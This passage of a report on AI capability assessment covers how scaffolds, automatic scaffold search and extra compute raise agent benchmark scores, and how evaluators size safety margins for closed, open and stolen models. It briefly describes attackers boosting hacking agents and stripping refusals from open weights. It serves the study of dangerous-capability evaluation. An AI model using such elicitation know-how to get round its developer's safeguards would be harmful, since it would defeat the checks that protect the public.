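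A bigger problem is that the old and new models ran in different scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wide range depends on a single entry, the SWE-agent run from June 2024. That run may also have used an earlier version of the model, since some of the other entries used a version from October 2024. Without it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's range is 4.6 points, or 0.18 in log-odds, which is less than the 0.24 for the two Opus models. SWE-agent is also the lowest entry in GPT-4o's 15.6-point range. The ranges may therefore have narrowed because people stopped using poor scaffolds.

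The benchmark is also flawed. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data and that some tests reject correct solutions. A model that has memorized a solution depends little on its scaffold, and faulty tests keep all scores below 100%, so both flaws could make recent scaffolds look more alike than they are.

The table is better evidence about training. In SWE-agent with tools, the score rose by 24 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4, far more than the difference between any two of the later scaffolds. A very simple scaffold can also do well on this benchmark. Liu and Han found that mini-SWE-agent matched Claude Code on average.

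### Larger gaps on Terminal-Bench

The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, suggests that scaffolds still matter. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds. The median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points, and 14 of the 20 had gaps of 10 points or more. Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in a scaffold produced by Meta-Harness, a program that searches for better scaffolds.

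Entrants choose their own scaffolds and budgets, so these gaps are probably wider than a controlled test would find. A range also tends to grow with the number of entries, even if the scaffolds are equally good. And some entrants have fitted their scaffolds to the test. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Meta-Harness searched for its coding scaffolds on the same Terminal-Bench tasks it reported scores for.

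Training still accounts for large gains on this test. With the same lightweight scaffold, Terminus 2, GPT-5 scored 35.2%, GPT-5.2 54.0% and GPT-5.3-Codex 64.7%. The 29.5-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex is about twice the median gap between scaffolds.

### Automatically improved scaffolds

Programs can now do much of the work of improving a scaffold. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), Lin, Liu and colleagues describe a program that improves a scaffold in rounds. One agent attempts a set of tasks, a second reads the records and looks for the causes of failure, and a third edits the scaffold. The third agent also predicts which tasks each edit will fix or break. The program checks these predictions in the next round and reverses edits that didn't work.

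Starting from a scaffold with only a command line, ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex scored 71.9% with the same model. Lin and colleagues then tested the finished scaffold, without further changes, on other models and on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model and test | Starting scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Terminal-Bench 2 | 69.7% | 77.0% |
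| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Terminal-Bench 2 | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Terminal-Bench 2 | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench Verified | 75.2% | 75.6% |

The gains carried over to models from three other developers, which suggests that the scaffold isn't fitted to GPT-5.4 alone. But the program had worked on those same 89 tasks, so the middle rows don't show whether the scaffold helps with new ones. On the new tasks in the last row, the agent solved two more out of 500, though it used 12% fewer tokens. Lin and colleagues suggest that models with more room to improve gain more, but Gemini had the most room of the three and gained the least.

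In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs that automatically improve a scaffold do better than repeated attempts at the same task. They gave each method five rounds or attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Without access to the tests that grade the tasks, three models averaged 68.2% on a single attempt, 72.3% when each model chose the best of its own five attempts, and 67.4% after automatic improvement of the scaffold. With access to the tests, five attempts in the original scaffold solved 82.0% of tasks at least once, compared with 79.0% for the improved scaffolds. The study used a shorter version of Lin and colleagues' procedure, with half as many rounds and one run per task, so a longer search might have done better.

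The results were very different on games. On ARC-AGI-3, letting the program adapt the scaffold to each game raised scores by 80% compared with repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold. Wang and colleagues think games suit this method because they have unfamiliar rules, leave plenty of room for improvement and give detailed feedback.

Xia and colleagues tested transfer more strictly by improving scaffolds on 100 programming tasks and then measuring them on different benchmarks. Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the tasks used for the search but lost 4.1 on the new benchmark DeepSWE. Their own method, which gives the agent advice only when certain conditions arise, gained 1.1 to 7.9 points in all twelve combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The confidence intervals for the two best-scoring combinations include zero, but a gain in every combination still suggests a real effect, probably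 of a few points.

They also explain why strong agents are hard to improve. Let p be the agent's success rate in the old scaffold, r the share of its failures that the new scaffold fixes, and q the share of its successes that the new scaffold breaks:

change in score = (1 − p) × r − p × q

Suppose a new scaffold fixes 20% of failures and breaks 10% of successes. An agent that starts at 30% gains 11 points (0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1), but one that starts at 80% loses 4. The same scaffold can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one, even if developers trained both the same way. This could explain some of the narrowing on SWE-bench Verified, though Starace found larger scaffold effects for Anthropic's stronger models on harder GAIA questions.

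A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent can solve new tasks. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran agents many times on each task to find out whether better scaffolds make occasional successes more frequent or let agents solve new tasks. When the model had to predict the charges in 100 legal cases, an improved scaffold raised its success rate on a single attempt by 25 points. But over 64 attempts per case, the model solved 53 cases at least once with the old scaffold and 56 with the new one. Most of the gain came from cases it could already solve some of the time.

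Scaffolds sometimes help more when the agent has to search for information. Asked who produced the film *Blow Out*, a small model in the original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and failed in all 128 attempts. The improved scaffold searched for a name found in the first search, and the model answered correctly 122 times. But a larger model still solved more of the hardest questions in that test than the small model did in any of the improved scaffolds.

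These results support a weaker version of the view that scaffolds add a lot. Improving scaffolds automatically is cheap enough that an assessor should expect people to try it on old models. The gains have been small so far on new programming tasks, but they can be large on unfamiliar games.

### Whether models depend on their own scaffolds

If developers train models to fit their own scaffolds, the models should do better there than in a simple common one. Xia and colleagues' results before any automatic improvement allow a rough check:

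| Model | DeepSWE: simple scaffold | DeepSWE: developer's own | Terminal-Bench 2.1: simple scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.1: developer's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.2% | 70.8% | 84.3% | 89.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 63.4% | 60.2% | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 65.5% | 55.8% | 85.4% | 86.5% |

All three models did worse in their developer's scaffold than in a simple one on DeepSWE, but better on Terminal-Bench. If training gave models a general advantage in their developer's scaffold, it should have appeared on both benchmarks. The simple scaffold was mini-SWE-agent on DeepSWE but Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench, so the pattern may just mean that mini-SWE-agent suits DeepSWE well. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had their lowest scores in their developers' own scaffolds, while GPT-5 had its highest in Codex.

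Hardy and colleagues attribute only about 1% of the total variation in results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to particular pairings of model and scaffold. That figure is an average, so a few pairings could still be seriously mismatched. Even then, training may not be the cause. For example, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, a scaffold that includes worked examples was one of the two best for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the second-worst for Claude Haiku 4.5, though both models come from Anthropic.

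Future models may depend more on their scaffolds. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to edit its scaffold as well as solve tasks, so that the two improve together. An assessor who moved such a model to a common scaffold would discard part of what the training produced. But scaffolds are also becoming more alike. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex had copied Claude Code's names for its hooks (points where users can attach their own commands), and that OpenHands could read Claude Code's plugins. If this continues, a model trained in one company's scaffold may have less trouble in another's.

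### Whether much is left to find

People disagree about what METR's 8-point gain in 2024 implies. Some think it shows that better scaffolding can add little once a developer has trained a model well. METR had put real effort into its scaffolds and beaten some of the public ones, yet it gained less than it could have by waiting six months for OpenAI to improve the model. On this view, even the best scaffold of the next three years may add less than the next model or two. METR's 2026 comparison supports this, since Claude Code and Codex had no clear advantage over METR's own scaffolds.

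Critics reply that METR mainly tests models, while companies such as Cursor employ people to build agents full time. They also say that an hour spent learning to write better prompts still improves results enormously, so one team's modest gain is weak evidence of a limit on what scaffolding can add. To rule out large improvements, an assessor would have to be better at elicitation than today's engineers and those of the next few years. Astra scored at least 36 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features, which shows that tests with a simple scaffold can still miss much of what a model can do.

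The critics are right that METR's result can't establish a limit. But its defenders can fairly say that later teams with more time and automatic search also found mostly modest gains over good scaffolds on ordinary programming tasks. Their case is weaker for unfamiliar games, and for dangerous tasks that few people have tried to optimise for. Some defenders also concede that reasoning models, which learned to think at length before answering, showed that further training could bring out a lot of unused ability. That is a reason to expect progress from training, but it also means that a thief who has the model and can continue training it might bring out such ability too.

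### An experiment that would separate the possibilities

The most useful observation would be how an old model performs in a new scaffold and how a new model performs in an old one. In this invented example, the usual comparison of old with old and new with new gives a rise from 40% to 70% in every row:

| Main source of progress | Old model, old scaffold | Old model, new scaffold | New model, old scaffold | New model, new scaffold |
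|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% | 43% | 67% | 70% |
| Better scaffolds | 40% | 66% | 44% | 70% |
| Training for the new scaffold | 40% | 43% | 45% | 70% |

The explanations differ only in the two middle columns. The last row needs one more check, because a stronger model might make better use of any advanced scaffold. The assessor should also run the new model in an equally capable scaffold from another company. If the model scores about 70% there too, it doesn't depend on its developer's scaffold. All the runs need fresh tasks, repeats and ample token budgets.

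CORE-Bench shows why the tasks and grading need checking first. Its original results looked like the last row, because Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 but not the older Opus 4.1. Most of Opus 4.5's advantage disappeared after researchers corrected the test.

The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard has a rough version of the experiment for two OpenAI models:

| | Terminus 2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 49.6% |
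| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 62.9% |

Switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 added 18.8 points in Terminus 2 and 13.3 in Codex. Switching from Terminus 2 to Codex added 14.4 points for GPT-5 but only 8.9 for GPT-5.2, so the newer model depended less on Codex. Both training and scaffolding mattered here, training somewhat more. But Codex changes almost daily, so the two models may have run in different versions of it. A proper test would run both models in the same saved copies of the two scaffolds.

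## What third parties can add after the assessment

An assessor who tests a model for dangerous capabilities can try only the scaffolds he can find or build at the time. Suppose that in March he tries everything within an amateur's reach, and the best scaffold completes 15% of a set of intrusion tasks. In June, a hobbyist publishes a scaffold that completes 35% with the same model. The March result was correct, but anyone who still relies on it in July will underestimate what an amateur can do.

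*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls improvements like this "non-model gains". They can come from giving the model more computation while it works, building a better system around it, or adding restricted assets that the developer's testers never had, such as classified data on software flaws.

Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, is an example of a better system. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, credit it as the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Outsiders have built similar agents. Most scaffolds add nothing comparable, so an assessor mainly has to worry about a few exceptional ones, which are hard to foresee. These cost far less to develop than a new model, and anyone can copy one once its design is public.

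### Closed, open and stolen models

How much third parties can add depends on what they have access to. Customers of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Someone who steals a closed model's weights has much the same technical options as the user of an open-weight model.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Stolen weights |
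|---|---|---|---|
| Who can improve it | The developer and its customers | Anyone with suitable hardware | The thief and anyone he shares the weights with |
| By what means | Prompts, tools, scaffolds and more tokens; fine-tuning if the developer offers it | All of these, plus any further training, including training that removes refusals | The same as for an open-weight model |
| Can the developer see the improvements? | Partly, from requests and replies | Only if people publish them | Probably not |
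| Can the developer withdraw access? | Yes | No | No |

Customers can add a lot to a model without having its weights. According to Goemans and colleagues, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code in autumn 2025. The developer of a closed model can respond to misuse. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, suggest monitoring requests and replies, then removing features or limiting how often a customer can use the model. But an attacker who loses access may be able to use the same scaffold with another model.

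People who have the model's weights can make larger changes. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes how the developers of the open model OLMoE raised its average test score from 35 to 48 by redoing the later stages of training while leaving most of the original training unchanged. An outsider with enough skill and hardware could do the same.

Open-weight models can also catch up with closed ones by using more computation per task. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A developer therefore can't assume that an open model will stay harmless just because better closed models exist.

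A stolen model may improve more slowly than a popular open one because fewer people will work on it. But the thief could be a state with its own specialists, and would have no reason to publish what they find. With an open model, the assessor can at least read about other people's improvements and test them.

### Later gains as extra training

Percentage points on different tests are hard to compare, so Davidson and colleagues express each improvement as the amount of extra training that would have had the same effect. Let C be the computation that went into training a model. Suppose a better scaffold raises the model's score from 40% to 55%. The researcher estimates C′, the computation needed to train a similar model that scores 55% without the scaffold. Then:

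compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

If the similar model would need five times as much training computation, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took results from published papers, which often gave only a lower bound on the gain. In one paper, a small version of GPT-3 wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a second model chose the best. Together they beat a version of GPT-3 that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training computation.

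In other cases, the estimate is based on the assumption that scores rise by the same amount each time training computation doubles. For example, a model with 200 times the training computation scored 20 points higher on a maths test, while a better way of checking answers added 8 points. The estimated gain from better checking is therefore equivalent to multiplying training computation by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

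| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on some tests, none on translation | About the same |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times as much |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on one maths test | 200 times as much |
| LATS, an agent scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on one programming test | About 80 times as much |

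Most of the improvements in the paper had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Any fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Epoch AI's summary, which has the same title as the paper, gives the range as 5 to 20.

UK AISI also equates the effect of elicitation with using five to twenty times the training computation. It attributes this figure to "research" rather than to its own measurements. The figure matches Epoch AI's summary, which suggests that both come from Davidson and colleagues, so they shouldn't count as two independent estimates.

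The evidence is weakest for agent scaffolds. Extra training doesn't let a model do agent tasks without a scaffold, so there is often no C′ to estimate. LATS was the only agent scaffold whose effect Davidson and colleagues could estimate. GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt on a programming test, and they estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much computation to train. OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used to train either model.

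The measure can also be too high. Researchers tend to choose tests on which their method does well. If extra training barely helps on a test, even a small improvement will look equivalent to a huge amount of computation. One estimate was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of their highest figures were implausible. They also expected diminishing returns from combining methods, so two gains of 5 would probably come to less than 25.

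### How far the old estimates apply

These estimates come from models released in 2023 or earlier. Some of the gains are no longer available to outsiders, because developers now train their models to reason step by step and use tools. Davidson and colleagues already found that step-by-step reasoning helped newer models less. METR's agent work produced an 8-point gain. That result is also old and uncertain, but it suggests that outsiders can add less once a developer has trained a model well.

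However, more capable models can make better use of a complicated scaffold. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefited more from these methods. Goemans and colleagues think the same may be true of elaborate systems with many tools, even though simple additions now help less. The large effect of memory features on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores fits their view, but ARC-AGI-3 consists of games, and OpenAI had trained its models to use those features.

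A Princeton-led team (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly what an attacker could add in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They limited themselves to eight hours on one data-centre chip, costing less than $36, to improve a hacking agent built on an open-weight model. They used no outside help or stronger model. The agent's success rate rose from 58% to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

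That is a large gain for the money, but the tasks came from a competition for high-school students and the model was small even then. The starting figure also comes from a single attempt per task, while the best results come from allowing several. An attacker can often try again, but a real system may lock him out after a few failures. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing the two situations separately.

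An assessor can measure some of these gains during the test instead of leaving them to the margin. Wei and colleagues advise raising the number of attempts and steps until the results level off. This can be expensive. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents kept solving more hacking exercises as their spending limit rose.

People disagree about how much unused ability released models have. In the discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one participant argues that evaluators such as METR either miss relevant capabilities and give false reassurance, or publicly do elicitation work that others can use. Another replies that a simple scaffold already does fairly well on a programming test, but that result doesn't show how much unused ability models have for dangerous tasks.

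No one has a good estimate of how fast such gains build up. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to extend the work of Davidson and colleagues into a trend over time, for use in judging the risk of open and stolen models, but they concluded that the data were insufficient. They acknowledge that they had to guess many of the numbers and that their "average task" was poorly defined. They recommend experiments on how well improvements combine, and direct tests of dangerous capabilities.

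For now, the range of 5 to 20 is best treated as a rough guide to what a collection of good methods once added, not as a forecast for a new scaffold on a current model.

### When a red team's result is an upper bound

Redwood Research avoids part of this problem by comparing people instead of methods. The developer hires a red team to play the attacker and measures what the team can do with the model. If the team is at least as capable as the real attackers, its result is an upper bound on what those attackers could do. A more capable team may still get much more out of the model.

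Redwood Research calls a stand-in of this kind a "bounding adversary". Its example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for terrorists acting alone. The team probably has more people than all such terrorists combined, and its members are probably more skilled. When someone publishes a better scaffold, both groups can use it, so the team should keep its advantage as long as its members keep working.

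The assessor therefore has to compare labour and skills, which is easier than predicting every future scaffold. The comparison can still go wrong, because even a strong team may miss a simple trick. In an example protocol for testing autonomous agents, METR regards a month of work without much improvement as moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But general progress in building agents may later make the same gains much easier.

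The approach also works only if a red team can plausibly match the attackers. If a developer publishes the weights, the entire machine-learning research community may work on improving the model, and no red team is more capable than that. In such cases, Redwood Research recommends forecasting how much capabilities will improve and repeating the test as methods advance. Each test then covers a period short enough to treat the methods as fixed.

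Goemans and colleagues think forecasting the effects of extra computation is more promising than forecasting the effects of new scaffolds, because performance tends to rise fairly regularly with computation, while a new scaffold can produce a sudden jump.

Repeated tests protect people only if someone can act on the results. While a model is secure on the developer's servers, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it when a retest gives a worrying score. After the weights are public or stolen, a retest can still warn the people who need to defend themselves, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

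### A margin in numbers

Suppose a model has a measured time horizon of 4 hours, and the developer has decided that it needs stronger safeguards at 16 hours. The assessor estimates how much later improvements could multiply the horizon:

adjusted horizon = measured horizon × later gain

| Later gain | Adjusted horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 hours | Passes |
| 4 times | 16 hours | Reaches the threshold |
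| 5 times | 20 hours | Fails |

The model passes if later improvements double its horizon but fails if they multiply it by five. The outcome can therefore depend on the assessor's opinion about scaffolds that don't exist yet, even if everyone agrees on the measurement.

The measurement is uncertain too. If the true horizon could be anywhere from 2.5 to 6.5 hours, a cautious assessor would start from 6.5. The model would still pass if later gains doubled that to 13 hours, but would fail if they multiplied it by 2.5.

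The compute-equivalent estimates don't settle the matter because there is no established way to convert them into time horizons, though a rough conversion is possible using calendar time. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the effective compute used in the main stage of training, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows more than tenfold a year. At exactly tenfold, a 5-fold gain is worth about 8 months of progress and a 20-fold gain about 16 months.

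If new models' horizons double every six months, those gains would multiply the 4-hour horizon by about 2.6 at the low end and 6.1 at the high end. The adjusted horizon would be roughly 10.5 hours at the low end, which passes, and 24 hours at the high end, which fails. If horizons double every four months, even the low end would fail, at about 17 hours. The result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has tested for this purpose.

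The margin also has to last until the developer can next do something about the model. Suppose that outsiders' improvements multiply the horizon by five every year. The developer of a closed model retests it every six months and needs another two months to run the test and respond. The developer of an open-weight model expects people to use it for two years:

| | Gain before anyone can respond | Adjusted horizon |
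|---|---|---|
| Closed model, 8 months | 5^(8/12), or about 2.9 times | 11.7 hours |
| Open-weight model, 2 years | 5², or 25 times | 100 hours |

The closed model passes and the open one fails, although both have the same horizon today. Gains would probably slow as people used up the easy improvements, so 100 hours is likely too high. The closed model passes only if nobody steals it. If theft is a serious possibility, the developer needs a margin for that too, or better security.

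### METR's example protocol

In METR's protocol, the assessor converts the model's results on the test tasks into a horizon, then adjusts it for what the developer plans to do next. For example, the adjustment includes the effect of extra computation if the developer plans to train a larger model, and the effect of other people's fine-tuning if it plans to publish the weights. The assessor then compares the adjusted horizon with thresholds for actions such as keeping the weights, using the model inside the company or releasing it.

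The protocol calculates the horizon differently from the 50% figure METR reports now. It divides tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. The lowest level covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and each later level covers tasks four times as long, up to 256 hours. The assessor adds up the model's average success rates on the seven levels to get a number L:

horizon in minutes = 4^L

A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels, and on none at the last two, has an L of 3.34 and a horizon of about 103 minutes.

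On this scale, going from 4 hours to 16 hours requires L to rise by exactly one. A better scaffold could achieve that by raising success rates by 20 percentage points on each of five levels. An average gain of 8 points across all seven levels, which is what METR itself gained on other tasks, would slightly more than double the horizon. A gain of 16 points would multiply it by about 4.7, enough to fail the assessment. Scaffold improvements that look modest in percentage points can therefore use up a large margin.

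METR doesn't specify how large the adjustment should be, and it had no set of thresholds it felt able to defend. It offered only a very cautious rule for models with a horizon below 1 hour, which it thought were unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe if released or trained with up to four times as much computation. The rule helps little with today's leading models. METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, though it used the newer method.

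METR wanted a full evaluation to take less than a month and cost less than $2 million. It considered repeating the evaluation each time effective training compute doubled, and estimated that ten evaluations a year would cost $20 million. Retesting a released model in a promising new scaffold should be much cheaper, because the tasks and scoring already exist.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media, and reassess released models when a new technique appears. This would catch a public scaffold sooner than a test every six months. Scheduled tests are still useful because attackers may keep their best methods private, and a red team that keeps working might discover those methods too.

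If a model reaches a threshold, METR would often have the developer pause and run a better evaluation before paying for expensive safeguards. That avoids overreacting to a crude test, but it also lets the developer design a new test that the model will pass. METR recommends that independent experts examine any replacement test.

A developer can also build a safety margin into the pass mark. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated the danger threshold as reached once the model passed half the tasks. This is easier to apply than a forecast, but it doesn't protect against a scaffold that lets the model do tasks it currently never completes.

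### Whether newer models overtake the gains

Some people think margins for old models matter little, because developers release better models faster than outsiders can improve old ones. If good scaffolds and fine-tuning are worth 8 to 16 months of progress, a model released a year or so later may do as well in a simple scaffold as the improved older model. An attacker would then switch to the newer model, which its developer will have assessed separately. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the most impressive scaffolds, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier.

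The objection is convincing when attackers can use the newer model just as easily. If a stronger open-weight model is already available without safeguards, a better scaffold for last year's model adds little to the danger. But the newer model may be closed, protected by safeguards or too expensive, while the old one is free and its refusals are easy to remove. In that case, Goemans and colleagues argue, later improvements to the old model let more people do dangerous things, even if the most capable system in the world has not improved.

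A 12-month lead may be enough for software companies to fix the flaws that the next generation of models will find, but they lose that time if an improved scaffold lets attackers find the same flaws with last year's model. A general-purpose scaffold may also work with the newer model, so that model needs its own margin.

### The cost of a wide margin

An assessor could avoid most underestimates by choosing a very large margin, but harmless models would then fail. With a threshold of 16 hours and a 20-fold margin, any model with a measured horizon above 48 minutes would need the stronger safeguards. Nearly every useful agent might fail, and the test would no longer distinguish the ones that need attention.

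Unnecessary safeguards also do direct harm. Customers wait longer for the model, filters block legitimate work such as looking for flaws in one's own software, and the developer spends money it could have used to protect a more dangerous model. If a rule repeatedly restricts models that turn out to be harmless, developers will press for a higher threshold, which could cancel out the extra margin.

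A small allowance is riskier when the decision can't be reversed. The developer of a closed model can start with a modest allowance, monitor how people use the model, and add safeguards if a retest shows faster improvement than expected. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that developers who monitor their models after release may need smaller allowances. Someone who publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them, so the allowance has to be right before release.

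A developer that plans to publish weights could better estimate what third parties can add by first offering the model only through its own servers. Six months of use would show how much customers' prompts, tools and scaffolds add, but not what people could do by retraining the model. The developer would also need a team with full access to the weights to try retraining it before publication.
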